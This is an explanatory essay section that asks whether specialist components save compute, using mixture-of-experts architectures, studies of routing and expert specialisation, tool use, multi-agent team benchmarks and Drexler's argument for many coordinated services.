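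Jarvis and colleagues prove that a dense network never achieves this separation on problems of this type. Features and positions occur together in training, so the network learns to rely on both, and an unfamiliar position then disturbs its answer. Dividing only the output side of the network doesn't solve the problem. Two modules solve it if one receives only the features and the other only the positions, but the problem returns if any position information reaches the feature module.

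The proof covers only linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, so a separate experiment tested the prediction on an ordinary image network. Each image showed three handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to name each digit and also pick the full three-digit number from 1,000 options. A dense network learned both tasks but named the digits poorly in new images. A network with two separate streams, each half as wide, named them almost perfectly. In most layers, the two streams together have about half as many connections as the dense network because neither stream connects to the other, so in this test the separate streams gave a better result with less compute per image.

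However, the researchers knew where the boundary belonged and drew it themselves, and few real tasks have such a clear one. A module meant to detect red will learn something else if many of its red training images contain a Ferrari logo. The result agrees with Boopathy and colleagues' finding that modules help when their boundaries match the task, and it adds a reason why ordinary training has trouble finding those boundaries.

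Even when a dense network forms specialist parts, they don't directly save compute, because every token still passes through all of them. Skipping weak neurons doesn't help much either, because identifying them requires computing their outputs first. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, that step uses two of each neuron's three sets of weights, so skipping the remaining set for weak neurons would save less than a third of the work in the layers containing these neurons. Larger savings require predicting which parts a token will need before running them.

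## Systems built from specialists

In a mixture of experts, a small set of weights called a router picks the few parts of the network, called experts, that run on each token. Most leading open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, now use this design. An expert in this sense need not specialise in any subject, so the name alone is not evidence for claim 4.

### How a mixture of experts works

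Most of the parameters in a typical transformer are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces some or all of these layers with many small networks side by side, the experts, plus a router. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies the numbers that represent the token by its own weights, which gives a score for every expert.
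2. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. The k experts with the largest shares process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each output by its expert's share and adds up the results.

As a formula:

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Here x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is that expert's share. For example, four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 get shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Many designs rescale these two shares to add up to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27.

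Every such layer has its own router and its own experts, so a token passes through a different set of experts in each one. An expert is therefore a small part of one layer, not a complete model of a subject like medicine or law.

Without any correction, a router tends to overuse a few experts. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more. Developers usually prevent this by adding a balancing term to the loss:

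balancing term = a × n × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ

In this formula, n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average share the router gives that expert, and a is a small constant. If each token goes to one expert and the tokens are spread evenly, the term equals a. If every token goes to the same expert with a share of 1, the term is n times as large. DeepSeek's recent models rely mainly on a different method, which raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones during training.

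Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991 to reduce interference between subtasks by having separate networks specialise. On a task of telling vowels apart, their mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks. But every expert ran on every input, so the design didn't reduce the computation per input. By 2017 the main attraction of mixtures was size rather than specialisation. That year Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only the top few experts, which let them build language networks with up to 137 billion parameters while keeping the computation per token modest.

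### What the design really saves

DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters in use on each token, its training compute was about

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every parameter had run on every token, the total would have been 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 times as much. The gap is wider for its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.2 × 10²⁶ for a dense network of the same size.

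Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among large open-weight models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which is the same size, lists 896 experts, of which 16 run on any given token, plus two shared experts that run on every token. The top eleven models in the ranking each use about 3% to 7% of their parameters per token.

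These ratios overstate the saving, because a dense network with 1.6 trillion parameters would almost certainly do better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fair comparison is with a dense network of equal ability, which would be much smaller. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, made that comparison using more than 300 trained networks. They held the compute per token fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Adding experts lowered the loss every time, but by less and less. For experts of nearly the best size and a budget of 10²² FLOP, their fitted formula gives roughly these savings:

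| Share of experts that run on a token | All experts' parameters relative to those in use | Compute a dense network needs to match the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| 12.5% | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| 3.1% | 32 times | 7 times |
| 0.8% | 125 times | 11 times |

Under this formula, the saving at 10²² FLOP is at most about 14-fold, however many experts a developer adds. Tian and colleagues tested one prediction on a larger pair of networks, each trained on a trillion tokens. The mixture used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token and slightly outperformed a dense network with 6.1 billion. It had 20 times as many parameters as it used per token, but the saving was about sevenfold.

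The saving also grew with the training budget. For a network built like DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives a factor of about 12 instead of 18, but this estimate extrapolates to more than 10,000 times the compute of most of the runs used to fit the formula. The results also suggest that Cannell's hundredfold allowance for the brain's idle synapses is generous, since a mixture of experts that runs 1% of its experts at 10²² FLOP only matches a dense network trained with about 11 times as much compute. This comparison is rough because brains and mixtures of experts leave parts idle in different ways.

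In some studies, the advantage does not grow with scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes work from 2022 in which the benefit of routing shrank as networks grew, and another result from that year in which it fell sharply beyond 256 experts. The first kept the amount of training text fixed, which may explain the conflict, because larger networks need more text to make use of their size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. Under those conditions, a mixture needs less compute than a dense network by a fixed factor, but each further reduction in error multiplies the compute by the same amount for both.

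Two other drawbacks offset some of the benefit. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more when their training text repeats, learning the particular examples rather than general patterns. Computers also have to store all the experts, including the idle ones. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

### Do experts divide the work by subject?

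In 2024, the French company Mistral checked whether the experts in its model Mixtral specialized by subject. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and runs two of them on each token. The router chose much the same experts for biology papers and philosophy papers, and only mathematical text produced a slightly different pattern. The choices depended more on the form of the text than on its subject. For instance, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert.

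Later that year the Allen Institute for AI found much more specialisation in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and runs eight for each token. Some of its experts handled far more than an even share of code or scientific papers. OLMoE's developers suggested that Mixtral may have started from copies of one dense network, which would have made its experts alike from the beginning.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMoE and two other models. They sorted exam questions into nine fields, such as mathematics and the humanities, and listed the experts with the largest shares for each field. On average, two fields in OLMoE shared more than seven of their top eight experts, while two random lists would share only one. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30%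 to 70% of the router's total weight. The router regularly sent common words such as "the" and "suppose" to committee members and spread technical terms across many other experts.

Part of this overlap may come from the method. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each question. If exam questions in every field end with the same wording, the router will probably choose similar experts at that point. They also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. But they didn't switch off an equal number of other experts for comparison. When the committee in a late layer was disabled, the model answered 62% of the questions and got only 3% right, where random guessing would have got about 15%, so the damage seems to have been more general than a loss of reasoning.

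Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They scored each neuron in the experts of six models, including two that Wang's group had studied, by its contribution to the output on mathematics, medicine, code, Chinese text and chat. They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

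For each kind of text, the 13% to 23% of experts with an unusually large share of the neurons that made the top group for only that kind together contained 66% to 83% of them. The router sent these experts more tokens from their own kind of text than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same expert often held neurons for several subjects. The experts are therefore only partly specialised by subject, and each specialised group of neurons extends across many experts.

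The format of the text mattered too. Multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. This supports the suspicion about Wang's results, because all the exam questions had the same format.

The balancing term also discourages a strict division by subject. If a batch of training text is mostly about law, sending all of it to a few experts that specialise in law would make the term larger. Developers train routers to save compute and keep the chips evenly busy, so any specialisation by subject has to develop within those constraints.

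A more direct test of whether the saving depends on specialists is to assign tokens to experts without regard to subject. In 2021 Stephen Roller and colleagues used a fixed rule that sent each token in the vocabulary to a preset expert. Their networks matched or outperformed networks with learned routers. DeepSeek-V4 uses this kind of rule in its first few layers. An expert that always receives the same arbitrary set of tokens can learn a lot about them, but it doesn't specialize in a subject such as law or chess. Most of the saving from a mixture of experts therefore seems to come from using few parameters at a time, so the saving is only weak evidence for claim 4.

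### Experts trained separately

The compute estimates for ten domains give a reason to divide experts by subject deliberately. If half of each domain's content is common to all ten, separate specialists take 10 times the compute needed for one domain, and a dense network takes 30 times. A network that learns the common half once, and runs only the shared part and the relevant specialist on each token, takes 5.5 times.

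Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta built something close to this in 2024 with a method called Branch-Train-MiX. They copied a general language model, Llama 2 7B, and trained the copies separately on mathematics, code and encyclopedia text. They then used the copies' feed-forward layers as separate experts in one network and averaged the other parameters. Finally, they trained the combined network so that its router learned when to use each expert.

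Separate training is convenient because groups of chips don't have to exchange updates after every step. It also keeps the subjects from interfering with one another. In Meta's tests, the combined network did better on average than comparable networks trained jointly from the same starting point. But while the copies train separately, the coding copy can't benefit from what the mathematics copy learns, and averaging parameters that have diverged can hurt performance, which the joint training then has to restore.

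*FlexOlmo* (2025) leaves out the joint training so that organisations can contribute to a model without handing over private data. Each owner trains an expert on its own data, and a router based on the subjects of the datasets connects these experts to a general expert trained on public text. An owner can later have its expert removed without retraining the others.

In tests with seven specialised datasets, adding the separate experts improved average scores by 41%. The combined model also outperformed a standard mixture of experts that had access to all the data and used the same training compute. This is some of the best evidence for claim 4, because it compares experts with known subjects against shared training at equal compute. It does not show that using specialists takes the least compute to build a general system, because the experts were added to a model that was already general,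 and their subjects came from datasets with clear boundaries, which ordinary web text lacks.

DeepSeek-V4's developers started from one pre-trained network and trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, work as an agent, and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from chosen examples and then from rewards suited to its field. The developers then distilled all the specialists into a single model. This model wrote its own answers, and training moved the probability it gave each token closer to the specialists' probabilities.

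DeepSeek also calls these specialists experts, but they are whole models, and users never run them. If separate specialists were always the most efficient final product, developers would have little reason to merge them. DeepSeek's method suggests that specialisation can make training easier even when developers want one broad network. As with any distilled model, the total training compute includes the compute used by the teachers.

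### Choosing among models and tools

A router can also choose between complete models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent easier questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned at length. Suppose the strong model uses 10 units of compute per question and the fast one uses 1. If the fast model can handle 80% of the questions, perfect routing reduces the average from 10 units to 2.8.

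This kind of router saves compute when a system answers questions, but not in training, since developers have to train both models. It also sorts questions mainly by difficulty. A weaker general model that handles the easy ones isn't a specialist, so the router doesn't support claim 4. It would support the claim if each model were the best in its own field and the combination took less training compute than a single model that performed as well in every field.

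Tools are much clearer examples of specialists. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 10¹¹ operations, two for each active parameter, to write one digit of a sum. A calculator program can add the two numbers in a single operation and never makes an arithmetic mistake. With this tool, the language model only has to recognise that a sum is needed and copy the numbers correctly. Biomni, a research system, gives a language model access to 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

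For narrow tasks with exact rules, a specialist can use far less compute than a general network. But people wrote many of these tools by hand, so they took no training compute. Their success shows that a broad system should hand over some of its work, but it is weaker evidence about whether the system's trained parts should specialise too.

### When a team beats a single agent

An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools and responding to the results. Developers can put several agents on one job, for example with a coordinator that hands out parts of the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested when this helps by running nine models alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their results. In the other three, they answered to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did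 some of both.

Across six sets of tasks, the average score changed as follows relative to a single agent:

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office work | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

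Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read company filings while another looks for news. A single agent had to do these things in turn and often didn't search widely enough. Minecraft planning is harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. Teams split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the first two jobs were almost instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used up their budget on messages to one another.

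Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain. Kim and colleagues predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, using measures such as the number of messages and how often errors spread. Their model predicted actual scores much less accurately, explaining 37% of the variation. The two programming tests used 20 tasks each, so the small differences there could easily be due to chance.

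Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds, but teams with a coordinator were still 285% above the single agent on their measure of overhead. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the financial result.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, controls for this more directly by giving single agents and five kinds of team equal numbers of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent matched or beat the teams with all three model families, except when the researchers made its input hard enough to use. The theoretical reason is that a summary can't contain more relevant information than the material it summarises, so an agent that has all the material can in principle do at least as well as one that gets only another agent's summary.

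Models make more mistakes when their input is long. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats the choice between one agent and several as a tradeoff between these mistakes and the information lost when agents pass notes to one another. It also describes work in which researchers completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. If one agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and a million steps practically never.

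Splitting the task helps because several agents can attempt each short step and vote. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of error, all wrong attempts agree, and the system accepts an answer once it is four votes ahead. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is about one in 100 million, so a million steps would have roughly a 99% chance of containing no error. This only works if the mistakes are mostly independent, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

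Larger teams also use more compute. In tests of building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, while total use kept growing with team size. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence on teams as mixed, with gains on tasks that divide well and losses on tasks whose steps depend closely on one another.

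None of this is strong evidence for specialists. In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, each team used one of the nine models, so its members, including the coordinator and the agent reading company filings, were copies of the same general network with different instructions. The gains on financial analysis came from parallel work, shorter inputs and checking, none of which requires specialist training.

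### Drexler's case for many services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known argument for building general ability out of separate systems in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that general intelligence could consist of many coordinated AI services, including services that develop new ones. Each would have a limited job, so no single system would need every skill.

Drexler's later article *Orchestrating Intelligence* updates the argument to cover language models. It describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised fields. Since training compute grows with the square of a network's size, the compute for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, for ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 with 5 billion each, for a hundred times as many. A large general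 model would select specialists and combine their answers.

Like Percival's calculation, this one leaves out the general knowledge that every small model would have to learn for itself. The smaller models also need much more text in total. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 500-billion-parameter model needs 10 trillion tokens, the 100 smaller ones need 100 trillion, and the 10,000 smallest need 1,000 trillion, about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Specialists could train on the same general text, but then they would use much of their compute to learn the same things.

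Developers commonly start each specialist from a general model, which avoids most of this duplication but requires somebody to train the general model first. Drexler accepts that training one model on everything has been unexpectedly powerful, and attributes the slow progress of specialists partly to the work people have to do to create and coordinate them. He expects AI to increasingly take over that work, and specialists to become more attractive as a result.

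One reply is that many systems that look like Drexler's services are really one general model used in several roles. A developer can create a "researcher", a "programmer" and a "reviewer" by giving three copies of it different instructions. That divides the work as Drexler described, but the system's breadth comes from the shared network, and three copies contain no more knowledge than one. A system such as Biomni fits Drexler's account better, because many of its tools contain methods and data that the language model doesn't have.

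Drexler expects general models to remain. He argues that "generality itself becomes a specialty", with large models interpreting requests and choosing who should handle them. A coordinator of this kind needs enough medical knowledge to recognise a medical problem and enough legal knowledge to recognise that the same case also raises a legal one. It must also detect when a specialist's answer is wrong, which can require nearly as much knowledge as producing the answer. The less a coordinator can rely on others' judgment, the more of the resources needed for breadth must still go into a single general network.
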